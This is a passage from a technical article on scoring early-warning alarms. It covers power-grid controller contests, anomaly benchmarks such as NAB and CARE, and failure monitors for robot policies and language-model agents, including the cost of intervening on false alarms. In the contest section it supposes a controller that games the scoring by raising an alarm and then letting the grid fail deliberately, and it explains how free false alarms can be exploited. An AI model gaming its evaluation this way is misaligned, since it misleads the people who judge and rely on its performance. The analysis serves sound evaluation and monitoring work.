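The edge of the warning window affects the score more than the shape of the scoring curve. In six of the two controllers' seven unwarned blackouts, the best alarm came exactly ten minutes ahead. The printed rule counts ten minutes as valid and would give 0 points, but the published score is −200. The training code also gives −200, because it treats an alarm that earns zero for timing as no alarm. An alarm one time step (five minutes) earlier would have earned at least 24 points, a difference of at least 224.

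The listed scores also differ from the leaderboard. Averaged over the 24 test weeks, they come to 55.4 for the winner and 41.1 for the runner-up, while the leaderboard has 51.9 and 31.2. The two sets of figures may come from different runs. Anyone reusing the rule should take it from working code and check a few scores by hand.

An evaluator would also need to change the time window. For the cracked water main, the alarm at 02:15 comes 45 minutes before the tank runs dry and would earn 84 points under the squared formula, if the area is counted as correct. An alarm at 02:45 would earn 36 points, although the crew needs 20 minutes and could no longer save the tank. A three-hour warning of a slow leak would score −200, the same as no warning. The lower edge of the window should be the crew's response time, and the upper edge should depend on how early an alarm can come and still be useful at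 that site.

### What the contest winners achieved

About 100 participants entered. The winner, Xd_silly, and the runner-up, SupremaciaChina, each got through 16 of the 24 weeks without a blackout.

| | Xd_silly | SupremaciaChina |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blackouts with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Average attention budget | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Share of time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |
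| Alarm score on the leaderboard | 51.9 | 31.2 |

The winner's controller plans up to four actions ahead and raises an alarm only if it finds no sequence that removes the overload. The runner-up's controller reacts to overloads as they appear, and a learned model adds alarms when it rates them appropriate enough. In one week, the runner-up sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout and had too little attention budget left to send another, so the blackout counted as unwarned. The winner had saved some of its budget, kept the grid running past that point, and gave a valid alarm before its own blackout much later in the same week.

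Only one of the nine valid alarms earned full credit for identifying the area. Random guessing among three areas would have been right about three times. Marot and colleagues also think some of the good timing was luck. In two of the weeks, both controllers' last alarms came close to the ideal time partly because the controllers had used up their alarm budget.

Operators would have found most of these alarms unhelpful. The winner ran for about 132 simulated days at 0.63 alarms a day, which makes about 83 alarms. It warned of five blackouts, so roughly one alarm in 16 was followed by a blackout. Some of the others may have been reasonable warnings of trouble that the controller then escaped by itself. Although the alarm rate was far below the control-room limit of 144 a day, the alarms would probably still have lost the operators' trust.

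### What the contest rule rewards, and how to exploit it

Blind guessing scores poorly under this rule because the window for a valid alarm is narrow and the budget limits how often a controller can send one. A controller that ignored the grid and sent an alarm every 16 hours would have a valid alarm before only about 5% of its blackouts and would average about −188 points per blackout.

False alarms lose no points directly and do harm only if the budget is too low when a real alarm is due. Because the budget stops growing at 3, a controller at the cap gains nothing by not raising an alarm, and an extra alarm does very little harm. An evaluator who wants to know the load on operators has to report alarms per day separately.

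The alarm score also depends heavily on how well the controller runs the grid. A controller that never sent an alarm but had only four blackouts in 24 weeks would average (20 × 100 − 4 × 200) / 24 = 50 points. The winner, which warned of five of its eight blackouts, scored 52. Comparing two controllers' alarms therefore requires the share of blackouts each one warned of, which was 63% for the winner and 50% for the runner-up.

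A controller could in theory cheat by sending an alarm and then letting the grid fail 35 minutes later, since a perfectly timed alarm earns the same 100 points as survival. Marot and colleagues checked the failed weeks and found no sign of this. The other 70% of the total score discourages it by penalizing blackouts heavily.

They also tested simple alarm rules. The first raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. They tested it with a controller that never acts and with one that searches for a fix by simulation, over 24 month-long scenarios that all ended in a blackout. A second rule also simulated the loss of each line the opponent could cut, and raised an alarm if this caused a serious overload.

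| Blackouts with a valid alarm, of 24 | Controller that never acts | Controller that searches for a fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First rule | 14 | 10 |
| Second rule | 21 | 13 |

Blackouts were harder to warn about with the better controller. It repaired many of the overloads that triggered the rule, so those alarms were false and used up the budget, and the remaining blackouts had more complicated causes. Something similar would happen if an engineer tested a novelty detector on a weak controller and then attached it to a strong one.

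### The 2023 edition puts a price on each alert

Many of the unwarned blackouts in 2021 came right after the opponent cut a line, too suddenly for any alarm to fall inside the window. Marot and colleagues concluded that a controller would need to predict what losing a line would do before it happened. RTE and the Île-de-France region, which organized the 2023 edition, built the task around this kind of prediction. According to *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by the winning company, Artelys, the controllers had to raise an alert when they expected they could not handle a failure in the next hour. The 2023 grid was larger, with all 118 substations and 186 lines.

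Grid2Op's training reward for these alerts ties each alert to a particular line and checks the alert when the opponent cuts that line. RTE sets the default values, including a time limit of 12 steps, or one hour.

| | Grid survives the hour | Blackout within the hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert sent for that line | −1 | +2 |
| No alert | +1 | −10 |

Under these scores, an alert is better than silence when the probability p that losing the line leads to a blackout is above 1/7, about 14%. An alert earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, and silence earns (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p, so the alert is better when 14p exceeds 2. A correct alert scores 12 points more than silence and a false one scores 2 points less, so one warned blackout offsets six false alerts.

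This only partly corrects the lack of a penalty for false alarms in 2021. The reward is zero when no line goes down, so a controller could keep an alert on a weak line all week and lose 2 points only each time that line went out and the grid survived. An operator would have to deal with the alert all week. The rule also gives no extra credit for a longer lead time. The alert only has to be present when the line goes out, which leaves the operator whatever time the grid takes to collapse, possibly five minutes.

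The contest's scorer (RTE, 2023) weights the alert score at 25%, grid operation at 60% and renewable energy use at 15%. It also sets a floor of −300 on the alert score for each scenario, so that one disastrous week cannot dominate the average. Applying the weights to the scores Artelys published for the top three reproduces their totals.

| | Running the grid | Renewables | Alerts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
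| Artelys | 61.52 | 85.1 | 61.13 | 64.96 |
| Second place | 61.93 | 98.1 | 48.97 | 64.11 |
| Third place | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 | 60.82 |

The second-placed controller was ahead on both of the other parts, so the alerts decided the contest. It would have won if the alerts had counted for less than about 19%, with the other two weights kept in the same proportion. In 2021 the weights did not affect who came first, because the winner led on both parts.

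Later work on the same simulator has focused on predicting failures. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024) collected about 40,000 data points on the failures of three controllers, found five groups of failures with distinct causes, and tried five types of model for forecasting them. LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, was the most suitable. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) describes a European platform for grid assistants whose alarm functions include failure prediction, alongside an interface that notifies operators of risks. An evaluator could score forecasters like these with either contest rule. Unlike a novelty detector, though, such a forecaster learns from past failures, and a plant with four failures a year will have few to learn from.

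### The Numenta window

The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark (NAB), which Lavin and Ahmad published in 2015, has the best-known rule for rewarding early detection. It places a window around each labeled anomaly and gives the first alarm inside the window a credit that falls from the start of the window to its end:

credit = 2 / (1 + e^(5y)) − 1

Here y is the alarm's position in the window, from −1 at the start to 0 at the end. The first alarm in a window earns 0.99 at the start, 0.85 in the middle and 0 at the end, and later alarms in the same window add nothing. A window with no alarm subtracts 1 point, and a false alarm well away from any window subtracts 0.11. The benchmark then rescales the total so that a detector that never raises an alarm gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100.

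The benchmark has three sets of weights, called application profiles. The standard profile uses the values above, another doubles the penalty for a false alarm to 0.22, and the third doubles the penalty for a missed anomaly to 2. A user with little tolerance for false alarms can therefore read a different column of the table, but the benchmark's designers chose all three sets of weights.

Together the windows cover 10% of the recording, and each is centered on its label. In a month of pump readings with one fault, the window would last three days, from 36 hours before the onset to 36 hours after it. An alarm 36 hours before the main cracks would get a credit of 0.99, one at the moment of the crack would get 0.85, and one at 03:00, when the tank is already empty, would get 0.84. The rule would barely distinguish an alarm that could save the tank from one that could not, and it would give the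 most credit to an alarm raised before there was anything to detect.

A wide window also rewards lucky guesses. A program that raises a single alarm at a random moment in the month has about a 10% chance of hitting the window, and a hit scores about 86 out of 100 on average. If a researcher runs the program ten times and reports the best result, the chance of at least one hit is about 65%.

*A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* tested more than 20 measures for this kind of weakness by comparing real detectors with random ones. The measures differed by up to a factor of ten in how well they separated the two, and NAB and point adjustment were among those with very limited resistance to random scores. The measures that usually resist random scores all count an alarm only if it agrees with the fault for long enough, whereas NAB needs only a single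 flagged reading. The 2021 contest also accepts a single alarm, but random alarms are less likely to score well there because its window is 50 minutes long instead of a tenth of the recording.

The same taxonomy lists tolerance of imprecise labels as a separate property, meaning that the score hardly changes when the labeled edges of a fault move slightly. Wide windows provide this tolerance. If the onset in the pump log is off by two hours, NAB's score barely changes. An evaluator with imprecise labels therefore has some reason to widen the window, but a wider window also gives more credit for detections that happen by chance.

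The European Space Agency's benchmark for satellite telemetry treats early alarms in nearly the opposite way to NAB. Its timing curve draws on a survey of spacecraft operators, who treat alarms that come too early as false. An alarm at the onset gets full credit, and an alarm before or after it gets less. The alarm 36 hours before the crack, which has the best possible NAB score, would get little or no credit. The curve requires an accurate onset time, which is rarely available for a slow leak.

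### CARE for wind turbines

Wind farm operators have more time to act on a warning than a grid control room does. A bearing may deteriorate for days or weeks, so a useful warning lets a crew schedule a repair. *CARE to Compare* (Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich, 2024) provides a dataset and a scoring rule for evaluating such warnings. The dataset has 95 recordings from 36 turbines on three wind farms, with a reading every ten minutes. Each recording has a year of training data followed by 4 to 98 days of test data. The test period contains a developing fault in 44 recordings and is normal in the other 51.

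The score's name stands for its four parts, each between 0 and 1:

- Coverage is an F-score on the readings of each recording that has a fault. It is the F0.5 version, which counts precision more than recall.
- Accuracy is the share of readings in the normal recordings that the detector leaves unflagged.
- Reliability is an F0.5 score on whole recordings. A counter goes up by 1 for each flagged reading and down by 1 for each unflagged one, and never falls below 0. A recording counts as having an alarm if the counter reaches 72, which takes at least 12 hours.
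- Earliness is the weighted share of a fault's readings that the detector flags. Readings in the first half of the fault have a weight of 1, and the weight then falls steadily to 0 at the moment of failure.

The final score counts accuracy twice, so that normal recordings matter as much as faulty ones:

CARE = (coverage + earliness + reliability + 2 × accuracy) / 5

There are two exceptions. A detector that never detects anything gets 0, and a detector with an accuracy below 0.5 gets its accuracy as its final score.

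For coverage and accuracy, Gück and colleagues leave out readings taken while the turbine's status already indicates a problem. The operator knows about these problems, and they are easy to detect, so including the readings would inflate the score. A pump station should likewise leave out readings taken after an existing low-pressure alarm has gone off. Gück and colleagues intend the counter to skip readings taken while the status indicates a problem too, but the printed pseudocode appears to have the two status values swapped, so that it counts only during those periods. Anyone implementing the score from the paper should reverse that condition.

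The earliness part does not measure the time of the first alarm. Suppose a fault develops over ten days, and each of three detectors flags every reading on a different set of days and no other readings.

| Days flagged | Counter reaches 72 | Warning before failure | Coverage | Earliness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 1 only | 12 hours after onset | 9.5 days | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Days 1 to 5 | 12 hours after onset | 9.5 days | 0.83 | 0.67 |
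| Days 6 to 10 | 5.5 days after onset | 4.5 days | 0.83 | 0.33 |

The detector that flags only the first day gives five more days of warning than the last one, but scores lower on earliness and coverage. Wind farm operators may agree with this ranking, since they could easily dismiss an alarm that clears after a day. But reporting CARE's earliness as if it were lead time would mislead readers, so an evaluator should also give the time at which the counter reached 72.

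False alarms lower accuracy and reliability, but the rule does not count how many there are. Each recording either has an alarm or does not, so twenty false alarms in a normal recording lower reliability no more than one does. The counter also has far more chances to reach 72 in a recording of 98 days than in one of four days. A detector that flagged each reading with a 50% chance would reach 72 in more than nine out of ten of the longest recordings and in about one in 200 of the shortest. The counter runs over the whole test period, which includes some normal days before and after each fault, so an alarm raised before the fault began still counts as a detection.

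Gück and colleagues compared five approaches. The always-on and always-off detectors scored 0 because of the two exceptions. Random flagging scored 0.50, which they treat as the level a useful detector has to beat. An isolation forest did not beat it because it flagged too many normal readings, and an autoencoder scored 0.66. A detector that flagged one reading in one faulty recording and otherwise stayed silent would avoid the rule for silent detectors and score about 0.4, almost entirely from its perfect accuracy. Most of the useful range is therefore between 0.5 and 1, and the autoencoder's score is about a third of the way up that range.

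The score depends on when each fault is labeled as starting. For one of the farms, the fault log recorded only when each failure happened, so Gück and colleagues estimated the onsets from the data. For the other two, they also used operators' reports and comments, and they think it unlikely that they set any onset too early. A late label turns correct early flags into false positives, which lowers the coverage of the detector that flagged the fault first.

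The threshold of 72 suits faults that develop over days. At the pump station, with a reading every 30 seconds, the counter would take at least 36 minutes to reach 72. Even if the detector flagged every reading from the moment the main cracked, the alarm would come at 02:36, four minutes before the crew's deadline. Gück and colleagues recommend a lower threshold for shorter events.

In 2025 Roelofs and colleagues adapted the score to district heating, where substations transfer heat from a shared hot-water network to buildings. They kept accuracy, reliability and earliness but dropped coverage. Dropping coverage makes sense if service reports show when a customer complained but not which readings were faulty, because scoring each reading would then be mostly guesswork.

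### Choosing a rule and its weights

The rules differ most in what they count as early and in who pays for a false alarm.

| Rule | Credit for an early alarm | Charge for false alarms | Labeled onset needed | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 grid contest | Highest 35 minutes before the blackout, none outside 10 to 60 minutes | Uses up a limited budget, no points | No, only the time of failure | Fixed by the organizers |
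| 2023 grid alerts | None, if the alert is in place when the line goes out | 2 points, only if that line goes out | No | Fixed, but adjustable in the code |
| NAB | Falls from the start of a wide window to its end | 0.11 or 0.22 points each | Roughly | Choice of three profiles |
| CARE | Grows with the share of early readings flagged | Lowers accuracy and reliability, no count | Yes | 1, 1, 1 and 2, adjustable |
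| European Space Agency curve | Highest at the onset, lower on both sides | None in the curve itself | Yes, accurately | Shape based on a survey |

Under the taxonomy, a measure is timely if its credit falls as the alarm moves away from the start of the fault. NAB and CARE fit this definition, but the 2021 contest does not, because the alarm time that earns the most credit depends on the blackout. An operator would classify some of these rules differently, because a crew's deadline also depends on the failure. The contest is the only rule in the table that, for the same detection delay, would score a burst main with an hour's margin differently from a leak with a day's margin.

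An evaluator can compare penalties for false alarms by calculating how many false alarms cancel the gain from one caught failure. In NAB's standard profile, catching a fault early instead of missing it raises the score by 2 points (from −1 to +1), which about 18 false alarms at 0.11 each would cancel. The table applies this calculation to the pump station with four failures a year, and includes ALARM, the adjustable rule by Wagner and colleagues. The third column shows the number of false alarms at which the detector scores the same as one that is switched off, assuming that it catches all four failures early and that the 2023 penalty applies to every false alarm.

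| Rule | False alarms one caught failure is worth | Break-even number a year | Share of alarms that are real at that point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAB, standard profile | 18 | 73 | 5% |
| NAB, fewer false alarms | 9 | 36 | 10% |
| 2023 grid alerts | 6 | 24 | 14% |
| ALARM, default setting | 2 | 8 | 33% |

For the air traffic controllers who kept responding promptly, at least about 40% of alerts were true. Only ALARM's default comes near that rate. NAB's standard profile would still score a detector with 70 false alarms a year above no detector, although a pump crew would probably have stopped responding to it by the end of the first winter.

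All of these numbers can be changed from their defaults. Gück and colleagues show how to weight each fault in CARE according to its repair cost, though they could not do so because they had no cost data for two of the three farms. The contest's window and budget are settings in Grid2Op. Since a change in one weight would have reversed the top two places in 2023, an evaluator should compute the ranking under a few plausible sets of weights, chosen before seeing the results. If the order changes, the parts of the score are more useful than the total. For a pump station, those parts are the timely detection rate at the crew's response time and the number of false alarms a month.

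## Working out whether an alarm is worth acting on

Contest organizers and benchmark designers set the penalty for a false alarm in the scoring rules above. An evaluator can instead work out the loss a false alarm causes at a particular site and the loss a true one prevents, then check whether acting on the alarms is better than ignoring them. The answer depends on the response as well as the detector. An alarm may be worth acting on if the crew can switch the pumps back to their default rules in a minute, but not if the only option is to shut the station down.

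Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, made this calculation for monitors of simulated robot arms.

### Trying different responses from the same moment

The researchers used two robot policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The episodes came from LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and LIBERO-Plus, which adds disturbances to them. Of the 1,562 episodes, 262 failed, all because the robot ran out of time at step 220.

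Every 8 or 10 steps, the researchers saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy. They later restored 10,083 of these states and ran the task onward from each one several times, for a total of 128,340 branches. They tried two responses. "Continue" lets the policy carry on. "Recover" runs a fixed script in which the arm freezes, puts down anything it is holding, backs away and settles before the policy takes over again. The script takes 20 or 30 of the remaining steps. Small random changes to the arm's movements make the branches from the same state differ.

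The recoverability horizon is the last saved moment at which the best available response still has a good enough chance of completing the task. If Q(t, a) is the chance of success after response a at step t, then

horizon = latest t at which the largest Q(t, a) is at least τ

The researchers set τ, the minimum chance of success, to 0.5. They estimated Q cautiously because each state had only four branches at first, rising to 16 if it was near the boundary. Three successes in four give an estimate of about 0.58, which passes, but two in four do not. CheckVLA's irreversibility time is similar but has no minimum chance of success.

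The table shows how many failed runs had at least one saved moment that passed. The last two rows are for a policy that the researchers weakened by adding random errors to its movements.

| Policy and tasks | Failed runs | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable by the script |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT weakened, LIBERO-Spatial | 51 | 50 | 43 |
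| OpenVLA-OFT weakened further, LIBERO-Spatial | 87 | 51 | 41 |

Continuing can recover a failed run because the failure was partly bad luck, and the same state often leads to success on another try. In the first row, allowing either response raises the count from 14 to 34. The script also typically left more time to respond. In the 13 runs with a horizon under both responses, its horizon was typically 40 steps later, though in two runs it was earlier. With the weakened policy, the script did harm, probably because it used up time the policy needed.

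In the other 32 of the 66 failures, neither response had a good enough chance of preventing the failure at any saved moment. Even a perfect detector could therefore have led to a likely rescue in at most 52% of failures.

The horizon also depends on the deadline. In a side test with π0.5, the researchers gave each branch a fresh time allowance instead of what remained of the 220 steps. The typical horizon moved 30 steps later, and 29 of the 55 failures changed between recoverable and unrecoverable.

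The chance of recovery does not always fall steadily. When the researchers ran 32 branches from every saved state of 20 failed runs, the script's chance of success dropped and then rose again in eight of the runs. The binary search in PREFAIL could miss this.

Alarms often came too late. If the only response was to continue, every monitor raised its alarm after the horizon in more than half of the failures that had both an alarm and a horizon. But the horizon came so early in many runs that an alarm at a random moment would also have been late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures. Evaluators who report how often alarms are late should therefore also report how often randomly timed alarms would be.

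### The break-even false-alarm rate

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop the attempt, reset the scene and start again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measure all costs in resets and set the cost of a time step, c, so that a typical successful run costs 0.1 resets. A typical successful run of OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus takes 97 steps, so c is about 0.00103.

Suppose first that nobody acts on the alarms. A share p of attempts fail, so each completed task comes after p/(1 − p) failed attempts on average. With p = 0.1372, this is 0.159 failed attempts. Each costs 0.227 resets of time (220 steps) plus the reset itself. Adding about 0.102 for the successful attempt gives a cost per completed task of

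C = 0.102 + 0.159 × 1.227 = 0.297 resets

Acting on the alarms changes this in two ways:

- A true alarm saves only time. The failed attempt would have needed a reset anyway, so stopping at step t_d instead of step T_f saves c(T_f − t_d).
- A false alarm wastes an attempt that would have succeeded. It costs one reset plus the whole expected cost C of getting the task done again, minus the time that the interrupted run had left, c(T_s − t_fa). Here t_fa is the step of the false alarm and T_s is when the run would have finished.

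If the monitor catches a share d of failures and raises false alarms on a share f of successful runs, savings and costs balance when

p · d · c(T_f − t_d) = (1 − p) · f · [1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa)]

Solving for f gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

f* = p/(1 − p) × d · c(T_f − t_d) / [1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa)]

One of the monitors counts the steps since the arm last made progress. It caught 87.9% of the failures, at step 133 on average. Its false alarms came at step 62, in runs that would have finished at step 116. Each true alarm therefore saved 87 steps, or 0.090 resets, and each false alarm wasted 1.241 resets, about 14 times as much.

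In 1,000 attempts, the monitor catches 121 of the 137 failures, which saves 10.8 resets. About nine false alarms in the 863 successful runs would use up this saving, a break-even rate of 1.01%. The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%, or about 63 false alarms, which used up 78 resets. Acting on its alarms raised the cost per completed task from 0.297 to 0.381 resets. For π0.5, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

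Even if a detector recognized every failure at the first step, its alarms would be worth acting on only if its false-alarm rate were no higher than 2.8% to 3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0% to 2.4% with π0.5. The researchers had chosen the monitors' thresholds to give a 5% rate, a common choice in the literature, so no monitor's alarms could have been worth acting on at the intended rate.

The formula also determines which part of the ROC curve matters. The progress monitor's detection rate must be 87 times its false-alarm rate for the monitor to break even, but it was only 12 times. If scores followed the bell-curve model used earlier, a detector would need an AUROC of about 0.993 to catch 88% of failures at a 1% false-alarm rate.

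### Good detection scores, no savings

The researchers also tested four other monitors. One detects jerky movement, another measures how much π0.5's proposed actions vary when sampled repeatedly, and two are versions of SAFE, which reads a policy's internal signals. They scored these and the progress monitor on five standard measures: three kinds of AUROC, a score that combines detection with timing (AUCPDT), and the share of alarms that came before the horizon. Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, this gave 75 results, and in 61 of them the monitor scored clearly better than the measure's reference value.

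They then found that stopping and resetting at each alarm did not clearly cost less than ignoring the alarms in any of the 15 cases. The counts of 61 and 0 overstate the evidence because the measures are related and the test sets overlap, but that can't explain a gap this wide.

Part of the gap comes from run length. Every failure lasted exactly 220 steps and successes usually ended much sooner, so a score that only counted steps got an AUROC of 1.000. The progress monitor had an AUROC of 0.979 over whole runs, but only 0.637 when the researchers used just its scores from an early window of each task.

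A rule that used no sensor data also did better than the progress monitor. It stopped every run that reached step 168 and used 0.0038 more resets per task than doing nothing, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

Comparing a monitor with random alarms is a weak test. Five of the 15 combinations had a lower cost than random alarms raised at the same rate, but a deliberately useless version of the progress monitor, with its scores reversed, also did on all four of its test sets. An evaluator should also compare using the detector with using no detector.

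Choosing the threshold to minimize cost did not help much. In five of eight cases, the lowest-cost threshold on the validation data produced no alarms on the test data. Having alarms trigger the recovery script instead of a reset helped more, reducing the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, depending on the monitor. However, the extra cost did not clearly fall below zero for either policy at full strength.

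With the weakened policy, which made failures common, one monitor, SAFE, beat doing nothing in three of six evaluations. Its largest gain was 0.0431 resets per completed task, roughly 6% of the total for doing nothing, in an evaluation where 34% of attempts failed. This is weak support, since SAFE got no favorable verdict in the tally of 15. That is probably because the tally used wider margins of error, which treat variants of one task as related.

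The study's results depend on its setting. All the tests ran in simulation, where a robot cannot break anything, and the researchers assumed the value of each outcome instead of measuring it. They tried valuing a typical run at 0.05 to 0.5 resets, and the progress monitor had a negative net value each time. They did not vary the harm a failure does beyond lost time, which is the assumption that matters most for a pump station. In these tests, a robot that ran out of time wasted only a few seconds, so an early alarm could never save much.

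The formula also assumes that each new attempt comes from the same mix of tasks. A robot that fails because its task is too hard will probably fail again after a reset, which would make the true alarms worth even less.

### Accurate predictions that made results worse

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, found a similar gap with language-model agents, programs that work through a task step by step using tools. They trained a small language model, the critic, to predict from an unfinished run whether the agent would fail. Its AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.94. When the critic put the probability of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to its instructions.

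The table gives the share of tasks completed by three agents, each built on a different model. HotPotQA is a set of questions that need several facts to answer, and ALFWorld is a simulated household. The last column gives results for the best of four versions of the intervention.

| Agent's model | Tasks | Without the critic | With the critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3-8B | HotPotQA | 57.0% | 54.7% |
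| GLM-4.7 | HotPotQA | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | HotPotQA | 64.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | ALFWorld | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | ALFWorld | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | ALFWorld | 16.1% | 16.6% |

An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also spoil one that would have succeeded. If R is the share of failing runs that it rescues and S the share of successful runs that it spoils, the change in the success rate is

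p · R − (1 − p) · S

The expected gain from intervening is positive only if the failure rate p is above S/(R + S). In a pilot with Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks, R was about 12% and S about 56%, so intervening would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, which gives a predicted gain of 4.5 points. The actual gain on the full set of 202 tasks was 2.8 points.

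Better prediction would not have helped much on HotPotQA. Vasudev and colleagues simulated a perfect critic that intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, and it gained 4 to 8 points, because most of those runs failed even with the intervention. Intervening at random, as often as the real critic did, left Qwen with a success rate of 49%, against 51% with the real critic and 57% with no interventions. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, often when the agent already had the right answer and then abandoned it.

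The researchers recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the intervention, before switching a monitor on. The formula is simple bookkeeping, so it will always hold for the pilot's own tasks, but R and S may change later. They are also hard to estimate. At a failure rate of 89%, one pass through 50 tasks includes only five or six successes that the intervention could spoil, so a figure such as 56% is very rough. Some of the published rates also conflict. One table counts 61 rescued runs and 62 spoiled ones for MiniMax, which would nearly cancel out, yet the agent's success rate fell by 25 points or more on HotPotQA.

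*Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) helps to explain why accurate predictions can lead to bad interventions. Zhang, Wan and colleagues returned ALFWorld agents to the same point in a task to compare continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds of case were so mixed along the risk scale that no threshold could separate them. Adjusting a confidence score to match observed frequencies cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions based on it.

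Training the monitor to predict how well the handover would turn out did help. In a test with an ideal expert, using the same inputs and the same kind of model, the average loss compared with the best possible action fell from 0.513 to 0.094. In a live test on 300 new tasks with a stronger model as the expert, a controller trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over less often than one triggered by failure risk (35% of tasks against 48%), and more tasks succeeded (45% against 37%). The improvement was small on two sets of reasoning problems, where the only available response to an alarm was to have the same model check its answer.

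A novelty score has the same weakness as a failure score, perhaps more so. A heatwave and a drifting pressure sensor may both get very high novelty scores at the pump station. The crew should probably leave the controller running in the heatwave but switch to the default rules when the sensor drifts, so the alarm would have to show which sensors caused it.

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026), a study of software-writing agents, shows that a predictor can get a high AUROC without using any information from the run in progress. Shi and Assunção scored each run by how many other models had failed the same task. This score had an AUROC of 0.92, while predictors that read the run reached about 0.62. An alarm based on task difficulty flags the runs that a retry is least likely to fix, so Shi and Assunção recommend judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes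 the failure.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) compared successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model. Early in a run, monitors distinguished the two with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55. Stopping runs early under a fixed computing budget became worthwhile at an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

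A water company that pools data from many stations could be misled in the same way. If one old station causes most of the failures, a detector can get a high AUROC by scoring that station higher every day, without showing when the station is about to fail. Calculating the AUROC separately for each station would reveal this.

### When failures are rare and expensive

RESCUE's robots lose only time when they fail. As an illustration, suppose each failure also did damage worth 10 resets, and an alarm always came in time to prevent it. A true alarm from the progress monitor would then save 10.09 resets instead of 0.09. The cost per completed task without a monitor would rise too, from 0.297 to 1.887 resets, so a false alarm, which means starting the task again, would cost 2.83 instead of 1.24. The break-even rate becomes

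f* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 10.09 / 2.83 ≈ 50%

Although the detector is unchanged, the monitor's actual rate of 7.25% is now far below break-even, and acting on its alarms would reduce the loss per completed task from 1.89 resets to 0.59. Damage equivalent to about 0.6 resets per failure would be enough to make the monitor worthwhile.

The 50% figure depends on the alarm's lead time. If the alarm came early enough to prevent the damage in only half of the detected failures, the break-even rate would be about 25%, because a late alarm saves less.

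Infrastructure failures are also much rarer than one attempt in seven. The table changes the failure rate and the damage but uses the progress monitor's other figures.

| Share of attempts that fail | No damage | Damage of 10 resets | Damage of 1,000 resets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13.7% | 1.0% | 50% | 87% |
| 1% | 0.08% | 7.7% | 80% |
| 0.01% | 0.0008% | 0.08% | 7.7% |

The break-even rate depends on the expected loss, which is the failure rate multiplied by the damage. If failures become 100 times rarer but each does 100 times more damage, the break-even rate stays about the same. A failure can therefore be very damaging without justifying an unlimited number of false alarms, or rare and still justify some.

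Rare failures also make the failure rate hard to measure. A station that recorded four failures in its only year of data could have a true average anywhere from about one to ten a year. The break-even rate is uncertain by a similar factor, so an evaluator should calculate it for both the low and high estimates.

Whether an alarm is worth acting on depends as much on how disruptive the response is as on how bad the failure would be. *Learning Burst-Aware Early Warning Models for Capacity Stress under AI Workload Surges* (2026) describes a system that warns of computing shortages in data centers. At the chosen threshold, it catches 91.4% of the shortages, but only 52.5% of its alarms are real. That is acceptable because the response is to pause background jobs, which is much less disruptive than an outage.

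In *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk*, Li, Beck and colleagues (2026) predict the probability that a bridge will fail within a set period, and recommend closing it when that probability exceeds a threshold. They choose the threshold that gives the lowest expected total cost from closures and collapse. On a Swedish railway bridge with a cracked steel member, the threshold for the sensors nearest the crack was about 0.062%. In a simple one-off choice, that threshold would be right if a collapse cost about 1,600 times as much as a closure.

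The threshold fell as the direct costs of a collapse rose relative to the costs of disrupted traffic. Li and colleagues also recalculated it as new data arrived, which by their model's estimate lowered the expected cost from €3.31 million with a fixed threshold to €1.287 million. An operator could not count on the same savings, because for the Swedish bridge the method used the next five recordings at each decision, which an operator would not yet have. The researchers stress that the thresholds depend on the assumed costs, which vary by region.

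False alarms that trigger an automatic shutdown can reduce safety as well as waste money. The process-safety standard IEC 61511 requires engineers to specify a maximum rate of false shutdowns for each automatic safety function. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives three reasons to keep that rate low: lost production, extra chances for human error during the restart, and operators who lose trust in the safety function and bypass it. Ye also notes that engineers often ignore the IEC 61511 requirement.

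Power grids have the same problem. Protective relays disconnect a line when they sense a fault, but they sometimes disconnect one unnecessarily or miss a fault. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* reports that unnecessary disconnections are by far the most common error in US data, and that relay errors have historically made most cascading blackouts worse. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*, which covers the western grid, describes missed faults as more serious because the fault stays on the system for longer.

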